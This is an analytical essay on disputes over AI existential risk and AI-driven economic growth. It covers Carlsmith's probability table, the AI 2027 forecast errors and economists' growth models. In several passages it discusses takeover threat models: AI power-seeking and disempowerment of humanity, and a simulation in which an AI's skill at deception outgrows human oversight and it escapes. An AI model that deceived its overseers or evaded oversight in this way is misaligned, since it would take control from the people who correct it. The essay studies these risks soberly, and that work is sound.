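Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's third step, so he considered three readings. One is that technologies almost never kill everyone, so we need strong evidence before we expect AI to do it. Alexander answers that the base rate depends on what we compare AI with. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species replaced its ancestor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Anyone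 who prefers one comparison has to argue for it.

Another reading is that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so its probability must be small. This fails because the number of futures depends on how finely you divide them. Someone could list dozens of friendly things the aliens might want and "prove" that the aliens are almost certainly harmless. The last reading is that we should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to the early claim, made before anyone had studied the question, that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people.

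Alexander's objection to the third step seems right, but his own rule for uncertainty isn't much better. He says someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, which also depends on how we divide the possibilities. If I know nothing about the aliens, I can't give 50% each to "they will kill us", "they will trade with us" and "they will ignore us". Alexander bases his own estimate of a 33% risk of extinction on his other beliefs about AI, not on the starship example, so he and Cowen would need to argue about those beliefs.

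Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered Cowen's essay line by line. His main point is that AI catastrophe covers many possible scenarios. Someone who saw the first fires could have made the vague but correct guess that humans would come to dominate other animals, even though they couldn't have predicted the steam engine. Mowshowitz reasons the same way about systems that are smarter and faster than people and can copy themselves. He thinks they will probably end up in control one way or another, and he expects most of the results to be terrible for humans.

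This is a better reply than the starship reply, because it explains how a broad outcome can be likely even when each detailed path to it is unlikely. But it works only if most of the paths lead to that outcome. Mowshowitz thinks that someone will give a powerful AI an open-ended goal and that taking control will be the best way to achieve it. Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking premise applies here, because showing that power is useful to an AI doesn't show that the AI would pursue it at humanity's expense.

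Cowen is right that uncertainty is a good reason to distrust long chains of reasoning about the distant future. It should make someone who is 95% sure of doom less confident, but also someone who is 99.9% sure of safety, which Cowen doesn't discuss. His claim that long discussion makes people too gloomy might be true, but he gives no evidence for it.

His fifth step is more important than it looks, because whether to build AI depends on what happens otherwise. A large risk could be worth taking if every alternative were worse. Mowshowitz accepts this and illustrates it with made-up numbers, in which humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if it lets China do so. But this comparison needs probabilities, so Cowen can't use it while also holding that radical agnosticism is the right response to estimates of the risk.

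### Carlsmith's calculation

When Cowen made his challenge, Carlsmith's report had been public for two years. Carlsmith is sympathetic to people who distrust all forecasts about distant decades, but he thinks we can do better than "brute agnosticism". Our decisions will express bets about the future even if we never write down a forecast. In 2021 he gave these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier premises are true:

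| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability: people can build such systems by 2070 (65%) and have strong incentives to (80%) | 52% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because the answer is a product, halving or doubling any premise does the same to the total. Only the two premises at 40%, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, can double without passing 100%. If alignment difficulty rises to 80%, the total becomes 10.3%, and if it falls to 20%, the total becomes 2.6%. Changing disempowerment has the same effect. Doubling both gives about 21%, and halving both gives 1.3%. So two people who agree about everything else, but differ on these two questions by amounts that seem ordinary in conversation, can reach totals that are 16 times apart.

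Some disagreements don't matter much. A critic who thinks Carlsmith is far too confident about the last premise could lower it from 95% to 75%, and the total would still be 4%. A risk researcher could raise every premise except the two at 40% to certainty and would get only 16%. Raising one of those two to certainty as well would give only 40%. So anyone defending a risk of 50% with this argument has to explain both why alignment is harder than Carlsmith thought and why people are less likely to correct the failures in time.

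Many risk researchers think this kind of calculation gives answers that are too low. Yudkowsky calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and assumed about a 50% chance at each. Trump's win alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad, but the method can go wrong for three reasons.

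People avoid probabilities close to 100%, and the resulting errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of five premises deserves 90% but a cautious person gives each one 75%, they will put the chance that all five are true at 24% instead of 59%.

People also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the probability of each later one. Someone who imagines the ordinary world at each step, instead of one where developers have already deployed a flawed and very capable AI, will pick numbers that are too low. Shapira makes a similar objection to Hanson's list of assumptions.

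Finally, the list may leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith says his report covers only one kind of worry about AI, so his 5% estimate doesn't include, for example, someone using AI to make a pathogen.

These are good reasons for care, but they don't justify abandoning the method. A vivid story about AI takeover can seem more likely than it is, and splitting it into steps is a sensible way to correct for that. Listing ways to survive, as Cappelen and colleagues do, can instead make catastrophe look too likely if each way is given only a modest probability. An obvious check is to calculate the risk both ways and also estimate it directly. If the answers are far apart, at least one of them needs more thought. Carlsmith himself warns about imprecise premises and subjective numbers, and he wrote an appendix on the problems of arguments with many steps.

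Carlsmith's calculation meets the fairer half of Cowen's challenge, because anyone can inspect its assumptions and change them. It doesn't meet the other half. The numbers are Carlsmith's judgments, and no data could show within the next few years that 40% should have been 30%. The calculation also doesn't describe a process, as an epidemic model does when it shows how today's infections produce next week's. Nothing in Carlsmith's table explains how a more capable AI makes alignment harder.

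### Two models that do describe a process

Soon after the podcast, a prediction market opened on whether Cowen would publicly agree by October 15, 2023 that someone had developed an actual mathematical model of the risk. At least one participant in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many risk researchers write, tried to give him one. They built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. The builder called the model too simple to be strong evidence and sent it to Cowen. By the builder's account, Cowen liked it but agreed that it wasn't evidence.

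If a programmer writes into a simulation that skilled deceivers escape oversight, the simulation will show them escaping. It can still help researchers decide what to measure, such as how fast deception and oversight are each improving and whether one is about to overtake the other. Until someone has measured those rates, the simulation only illustrates a worry that people already had.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, produced a more polished model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, and after that people live at whatever standard they have reached.

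The answer depends on how much people value more consumption once they are already rich. Jones uses a standard utility function with an added constant:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption per person, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. The constant ū is part of the value of being alive, and extinction counts as zero. Society should keep running AI as long as another year of growth adds more expected utility than the risk of extinction takes away. If g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk, the time to stop is when

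u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, which is 10. So society should stop when a year of life has become worth ten years of consumption. The results vary enormously with γ:

| γ | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
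| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, because becoming 55 times richer is worth that risk to them. With γ at 2, they benefit much less from being very rich, and as they grow richer, more wealth soon stops being worth the risk of death. Jones also finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI would cure diseases and lengthen their lives, since they would then be trading one risk of death against another.

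These results depend on the assumed yearly risk of 1%. If the risk is 2%, g / δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society shouldn't run AI at all for any of these values of γ. The model doesn't help us decide between 1% and 2%, because Jones assumes the risk in order to work out what follows from it. For the same reason, we can't use the model to answer Cowen's question about how the world would end. It does show why the question matters, because a difference of one percentage point determines whether people should run AI for 40 years or never start. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" is too vague to capture that difference.

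Cowen probably wouldn't accept every model that economists gave him, but even a model he rejects can improve the debate, because he can name the assumption he disagrees with and explain why. That is hard to do with a general mood of alarm. For example, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about a different model by Jones, in which a larger population leads to faster growth, Cowen said that it relied far too much on one factor. He pointed to the large increases in effective world population that hadn't made many fields more innovative.

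### The AI 2027 dispute

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kills everyone. Alexander helped write it. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks. The project also published five research supplements and the code for its simulations.

One supplement predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast covers capability and timing but not whether such a system would be safe, so even a perfect version would address only part of Carlsmith's first premise.

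The simpler of the project's two methods started from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the longest task an AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025, the best figure at an 80% success rate was about 15 minutes. The forecasters extended the trend until it reached the task length they thought an AI would have to handle to be a superhuman coder. One forecaster chose 1.5 months and another chose 10 years.

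They gave a probability of roughly 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. However many doublings there are, their total time never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity in less than four years. The starting point then makes little difference to the forecast, and so does whether a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 1.5 months or 10 years.

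In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. He pointed out that an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. He also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

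Titotal also found some plain mistakes. When he ran the model backward, it implied that AI research was going 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated a speedup of 3 to 30%. A graph the project had published and shared on social media didn't come from the model. In the more complicated method, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgment instead.

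Cowen linked to the critique the same month in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) and called it excellent. He said he had argued for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and considered the episode a vindication. He called the forecasters' first reply "a not very good non-response".

The forecasters did concede several points in that reply. They removed an argument that titotal had shown supported the opposite conclusion, admitted that the graph was misleading, and paid him $500. But they said his critique wasn't strong enough to change their overall median estimate significantly. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later added a note saying that it plausibly would.

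In a longer reply that December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project forecasters acknowledged "a few outright errors". They corrected the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made some smaller improvements of their own. These changes moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. This is one of the few exchanges in the dispute where someone published how far an opponent's objections had moved their estimate.

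A single bug accounted for nine months of the change. In the model, AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between those points, the code gave a factor of 3.1. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the factor above 1, which gives 1.9.

The forecasters kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. Their best argument is that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually bend upward. They answered the nanosecond objection by saying that a much weaker AI would be on an earlier and slower part of the curve, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

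Both replies are reasonable, but they support acceleration at some point, not 10% per doubling beginning in 2025. Lifland's own intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin when AI could do tasks lasting weeks or months, and he admitted that the formula seemed too aggressive for shorter tasks. The forecasters defend publishing it anyway by saying that the alternative to a flawed model is "vibes". That's a fair defense of building the model but a weaker defense of how they presented it, because readers who saw five technical supplements could easily think the forecast relied more on data than it did.

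### What peer review would have added

The dispute supports Cowen's request for formal models better than his request for traditional peer review. Unlike an essay, the forecasters' published code and numbers let a stranger find the mistakes and measure how much they mattered, including a bug that shifted the forecast by nine months.

Mowshowitz thinks the episode shows that public criticism already serves as peer review. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025), he called Cowen's demand absurd, praised the substance of titotal's critique, and said the critique was itself peer review. It appeared about two months after the forecast, and was both faster and more thorough than most journal reviews.

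But titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027*, and he examined it only because it kept spreading. This kind of public review comes after a work is famous, when most of its readers have already formed an opinion and will never see the corrections. A forecast that influenced a few officials but didn't attract millions of views might get no review at all. A journal editor would have sent the model to independent reviewers before publication, and could have refused to publish it until the forecasters answered every objection. titotal had to rely on the forecasters' goodwill, and although they showed plenty of it, others might not.

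Reviewers who build models for a living would probably have objected that the supplement had almost no equations, and that it treated the 10% figure as certain although the results depended heavily on it. They might still have missed the bug, because finding it took running the code and testing it on the past, which journal reviewers often don't do. According to the project, hundreds of people reviewed the text of *AI 2027* before it came out, but the mistakes survived. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, says its writer had tried the simulation and set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had still missed many of the problems that titotal found.

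Reviewers could not have settled the main disagreement, whether progress would accelerate, because eleven data points are too few to tell. Peer review would probably have produced a clearer paper with a later predicted date and a wider range of uncertainty, but Cowen and the forecasters would still have disagreed about what to expect.

It also wouldn't have shown much about catastrophe. Cowen's title refers to "AI doom circles", but titotal's critique was about when a superhuman coder would arrive. If that date is two years later, people have more time to prepare, which may lower the risk. But the delay doesn't change Carlsmith's probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the two numbers that most need the kind of scrutiny titotal gave the timeline.

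When work moves too fast for journal review, risk researchers could pay a skeptical modeler to look for flaws in the code before they publish. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 after a million people had visited its website. It could have offered him that much, or a good deal more, in March, before it published.

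## Why do economists expect so much less from advanced AI than many AI researchers do?

Growth is the part of the dispute where both sides have formal models. They mostly use the same ones but reach very different numbers. American output grows by a little over 2% a year. Dario Amodei says AI could raise that to 10–15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that growth could reach 30% or more within a decade. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT whom *AI's phony war?* (2026) calls the leading skeptic, estimates that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

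Acemoglu essentially multiplied three numbers. He estimated that AI affects about a fifth of the tasks in the economy, that firms can profitably automate about a quarter of those within ten years, and that this cuts the cost of each task by about 15%. That gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the whole decade. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned his inputs and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. But changing the inputs can't produce 15% growth, because the method covers only one round of cost savings from AI close to today's. It leaves out the possibility that AI replaces human labor in general or speeds up research, which is what the technologists have in mind.

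### How AI could make growth explode

An economy produces things with capital (machines, buildings and software), labor and ideas. At present, a shortage of labor limits how much good extra capital can do. A farmer's second tractor adds less than the first, and the tenth adds almost nothing because one person can't drive ten tractors. Advanced AI could remove that limit in three steps:

1. AI and robots do the work that people do now, so investors can buy workers as well as machines.
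2. The extra output pays for more AI and more robots, which produce more output.
3. AI also does research, so the machines keep improving and each round of investment produces more than the last.

The second step alone raises growth less than people often assume. Suppose an economy's capital is worth 2.5 years of output, the economy invests 20% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Investment then adds 8% to the capital stock each year and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 3%. Once labor no longer matters, output grows by 3% too. That is barely faster than today, although it could continue without any workers. If the economy invested 40% of its output, growth would be 11%. Doubling what each machine produces would also raise growth to 11%, and if research kept doubling it, growth would keep accelerating.

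The economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated this mechanism in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance if AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy gave it 10 to 20%.

Besiroglu starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can run two copies of everything and double its output. But it also has twice as many researchers, and everyone can use what they discover, so output more than doubles. For most of history, a richer economy could feed more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated. It settled at around 2% in the twentieth century because human populations can't grow much faster than a few percent a year, a limit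 that doesn't apply to AI workers. Besiroglu thinks this also explains why electricity and computers didn't cause explosive growth, since neither could fully substitute for a person.

The historical record supports either side, depending on the starting date. Vox's *How AI could explode the economy* recounts how the researcher David Roodman looked at the world economy back to 10,000 BCE and concluded that the growth rate has tended to rise. Critics usually start with the industrial era. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, despite steam engines, electricity and the internet. China and South Korea have grown at double-digit rates, but they were catching up with countries that had already invented the technology. The long record is a reason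 not to treat explosive growth as absurd, but it is too sparse and unreliable to show that growth will accelerate again.

### How a few slow tasks hold back the rest

Most economists who expect modest growth accept that this feedback loop is possible, but they doubt that AI will take over enough tasks soon enough to start it. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates bottlenecks, which economists also call weak links, with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal, and improving every other part would not have saved it.

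Economists express the idea with a production function. If Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i, and all tasks matter equally, then

Y = [average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output in some tasks makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks with limited output keep total output finite however productive the others become.

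The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, because the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (average of 1/Yᵢ)

Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so that total output is also 1. AI then takes over half of the tasks with unlimited productivity, while the number of people working on each of the other tasks stays the same. 1/Yᵢ falls to zero for the automated tasks and stays at 1 for the rest, so its average is 0.5 and total output only doubles, to 2. If AI does 95% of the tasks instead, the average is 0.05 and total output rises to 20. Spread over 15 years, doubling is growth of about 4.7% a year, and a 20-fold increase is about 22%.

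This calculation leaves the people whose tasks AI took over with nothing to do. If they move into the remaining half of the tasks and work equally well there, each of those tasks has twice as many workers and an output of 2. The average of 1/Yᵢ falls to 0.25, and total output is 4. At 95% automation, each remaining task has 20 times as many workers, and output rises 400 times. The table also shows what happens when tasks are harder to substitute:

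| Tasks automated | σ | Freed workers idle | Freed workers move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 times (4.7% a year) | 4 times (9.7%) |
| 95% | 0.5 | 20 times (22%) | 400 times (49%) |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3 times (2.0%) | 2.7 times (6.8%) |
| 95% | 0.3 | 3.6 times (8.9%) | 72 times (33%) |

The truth probably lies between the last two columns, since a laid-off programmer can't quickly become an electrician or a nurse. But bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth. Even with σ at 0.3, automating 95% of tasks in 15 years would produce explosive growth if people could change jobs easily. If the same change took 60 years, growth would be about 7% a year. So a great deal depends on how fast AI takes over tasks, which the formula doesn't predict.

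Clancy used an even stricter model to explain why a century of automation didn't accelerate growth. In his example, an invention requires many different tasks, and doing more of one can't make up for skipping another. Automating 1% of the tasks each year frees 1% of the workers to help with the rest. But inventing also gets harder, so each task needs 1% more hours every year. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or eventually covers every task.

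Besiroglu replied that partial automation would be enough. He thinks AI could raise output 10-fold or even 100-fold even if people always had to do a quarter of all tasks. With σ at 0.5 and workers who can move between tasks, the formula gives a 16-fold increase, so a 10-fold increase is plausible. A 100-fold increase would require tasks to be easier to substitute for one another, with σ at about 0.7.

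### Jones and Tonetti's projections

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Christopher Tonetti and Charles Jones, whose model of AI's risks and rewards the previous section described, estimated how much bottlenecks have mattered so far. They set σ at 0.3 and studied American data since 1950. They found that, for a given task, machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. The main benefit of automation therefore comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

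They also asked what would have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving. Even with better machines, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth that more labor and capital don't explain.

For this history, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool what share of tasks businesses had automated in each period. It estimated 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast, the gap of 3.6 points could be as small as 0.1. The 3.6-point figure shouldn't carry much weight until someone checks it against other evidence.

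Before making projections, Jones and Tonetti did two simple calculations like those above. Software is about 2% of the American economy. If AI made it infinitely productive, output would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. If AI instead made all the work a person could do remotely on a computer infinitely productive, output would rise by about 18% with σ at 0.3. They put such work at a third of the economy. Both times they assumed that displaced workers stay idle, so the results are better read as low estimates.

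Their full model includes the feedback loop that technologists care about: more output funds more research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They ran the model with two assumptions about the speed of automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that the model has stopped being a useful guide and that something dramatic would have happened by then.

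The paper therefore describes an explosion within about 35 years, even though its subtitle says weak links "tame" it. Its argument for slow growth relies on tasks that seem likely to need people for decades, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply, predicts that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs, because general-purpose robots will have arrived. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and thinks Jones's own model would give a similar figure with faster automation. That seems right, and it means that much of the argument depends on the prediction about robots, which people can check fairly soon.

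Dominic Coey objects to the model itself. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), written about an earlier draft with slower projections, he says its basic parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, so it is unlikely to change an AI optimist's mind. He suggests several changes:

- Research should be able to target bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back.
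- Ideas about AI should be separate from other ideas, so that the model can represent AI improving itself.
- AI might change how research works, by helping scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments. Jones and Tonetti assume that the process stays the same.
- The model should include digital workers, who multiply as fast as companies invest in them.
- People and machines might do bottleneck tasks together, so that better machines also make the people more productive.

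The point about targeting is probably the most important, but Clancy had a good answer to it in 2023. Companies have always had a reason to automate whatever is most expensive, and they spend far more on research than they used to, yet growth hasn't accelerated. Past data already include that effort, so Coey would have to show that AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove, not just more profitable to remove. His digital workers add less to the argument than they seem to, because the model already lets machines replace people completely at a task once they are good and cheap enough, and the dispute is over when machines will reach that point.

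Coey makes a stronger point when he says that decades of data can't reflect what people have learned about AI in the last few years. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by using the computer industry's pace, but there is no particular reason to expect AI to match it. Coey acknowledges that suggesting changes is much easier than building a better model, and he doesn't estimate how much any of his changes would matter.

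### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Alex Imas and Ben Moll, who has bet publicly against explosive growth, think AI's capabilities are already exploding. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call annual economic growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They ask readers to imagine how rich the economy would become before picking a growth rate. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, while becoming ten times richer in 15 years, and a hundred times richer in 30, takes 16.6%.

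They agree that an ordinary textbook model can produce an explosion. But they say it will happen only if five assumptions all hold.

One assumption behind the higher forecasts is that AI will automate tasks quickly across the whole economy. Besiroglu's best argument for this is that earlier machines each did one narrow job, and factories had to reorganize around them. An AI that can do anything a person can do could take over many tasks at once with fewer changes. Companies can also add computing power as fast as they can pay for it. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, but it doesn't settle how fast. AI could still be slowed by what Clancy calls a "billion little bottlenecks", which include licensing rules, clinical trials, and jobs that nobody has written down well enough for a machine to learn from.

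For AI to raise growth greatly, people also have to keep spending heavily on what it produces. When machines made farming cheaper, people didn't eat proportionally more, and agriculture became a small part of the economy. The same could happen to legal advice or software, while spending moves to care, housing and scarce materials. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) calculates that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, would raise total output by only 20%, even if people wanted twice as much of everything those industries produce. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between those industries' output and everything else is 0.5, and workers stay in their current industries, the gain is 11%.

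Technologists answer that expensive bottlenecks attract investment, so robots will eventually do the care and construction too. When a scarce material might limit growth, Besiroglu reasonably asks whether the economy really needs it, whether better technology could replace it, and whether a huge effort could increase the supply tenfold. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that if labor were free, the only limit on growth would be how fast factories and machines could make more of themselves. These answers don't cover what Imas, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, called the relational sector, which better robots can't automate because customers value the service partly for being provided by a human. Technologists would have to argue that people will spend only a small share of their income on such services.

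Moll and Imas's third assumption is that somebody buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. As Imas recounts in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the writer Martin Ford warned that an economy without jobs would run out of customers, because workers also buy the products. The technologists' best answer is that the income would go to the owners of the machines, and if they spend it on more data centers, robots and factories, that spending also counts as output. Anthropic's economists modeled an extreme case in which growth reaches 15% a year while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Such growth is possible, but it might not feel like prosperity to most people, and voters might not tolerate it.

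Explosive growth also requires that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the economy's value. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may bring AI's harms forward even while they delay its benefits, since breaking one link can be enough to cause harm. Technologists could reply that defenders will have the same tools, and that a year of 15% growth would more than make up for an attack that wiped out a tenth of output, though not if attacks kept happening. Of the assumptions behind explosive growth, a risk researcher and a skeptical economist could agree most easily about this one, because the attacks that worry the researcher also give the economist a reason to forecast slower growth.

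The last assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. Clancy doubts it because experiments take time. Patients have to get sick or recover, and engineers have to build and test rockets to learn why they fail. Besiroglu replies that a thousand times more thinking would let researchers run hundreds of experiments at once, design each one better, and replace some with simulations. These methods would work better for microchips than for a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear. Clancy also points out that the computing power used to train AI grew about 100-million-fold in a decade without a visible effect on economic growth.

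Moll and Imas go slightly too far when they say that all five must hold. In the arithmetic above, an economy that had completely replaced labor and invested 40% of its output would grow by 11% a year even if research did not speed up. The assumptions are also linked, because AI general enough to take over most jobs in ten years could probably do much of the research too. Shapira similarly said that Hanson's conditions for a sudden takeover were linked.

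Their claim also covers only 10 to 15 years, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth at some point after AI can do nearly all human work, which he expected around the middle of the century, so both claims could easily be right.

### A survey that fixed the capabilities

Forecasters may disagree about growth because they imagine different AI, so Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described the AI before asking for forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and they paid people for their time. In most results, they combine the company employees and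 policy researchers as "AI experts".

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as a person:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and unloads the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drives anywhere a person can.
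- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, writes prizewinning books, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, with 45% on slow and 13% on rapid. These are the median forecasts for the middle of the century, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario happens:

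| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, if rapid | Labor force participation, 2050 | The same, if rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Every group's overall forecast for the years up to 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5%. In the rapid scenario, economists raised it to 3.3% and AI experts to 3.7%. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025 and is already falling as the population ages. Economists forecast a fall in the rapid scenario too, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of it, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

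The economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are surprisingly low. AI would be better than people at most things, yet the economy would grow about as fast as America's did after the Second World War. Economists explained this mostly by the decades that earlier technologies took to spread, but also by an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The economy of 2050 is about 25% bigger in their forecasts for the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. That isn't far from the 18% gain that Jones and Tonetti calculated for automating only office work, with the freed workers idle. Many economists seem to have assumed that physical work would remain a bottleneck, although the scenario included capable robots. Karger and colleagues noticed something similar in the written answers, where people who departed from the scenarios usually imagined faster progress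 in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

Both groups were also very uncertain, which the medians don't show. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that annual growth in the late 2040s would be between 1% and 7%. The typical AI expert's 80% range was 2.3% to 9.3%.

To find out what people disagree about, Karger and colleagues split the total variation in the economists' forecasts into four parts. Some of it comes from differences between scenarios and some from the range of outcomes within a single scenario. Each of these then divides into one person's uncertainty and disagreement between people. The results for GDP growth were:

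| Source of variation | 2030 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's uncertainty about the effects of a given level of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between people about those effects | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

About 80% of the variation therefore comes from individual economists being unsure, rather than from disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what capable AI would do to the economy, and very little is about how fast AI will advance. Differences between the groups were also small compared with differences within them. Two economists picked at random may well disagree more than the typical economist and the typical AI expert do.

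Karger and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have anchored people's forecasts too close to 2%. Even the rapid scenario may be milder than what the boldest people in the industry expect. It also bundles many abilities, so two people could forecast different growth because they pictured different AI. The analysis would then count a disagreement about capabilities as one about economics. The researchers think this effect was small, because the written answers showed that people understood the scenarios in broadly the same way.

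They contacted 4,866 experts and kept 121, so the final sample may include hardly any of the people who publicly predict 15% growth. They also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. This is a common precaution, but the public argument is about those extreme answers.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion from Karger and colleagues. He compiled published forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035, with economists mostly at the low end and technologists at the high end. He wrote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, the forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace people.

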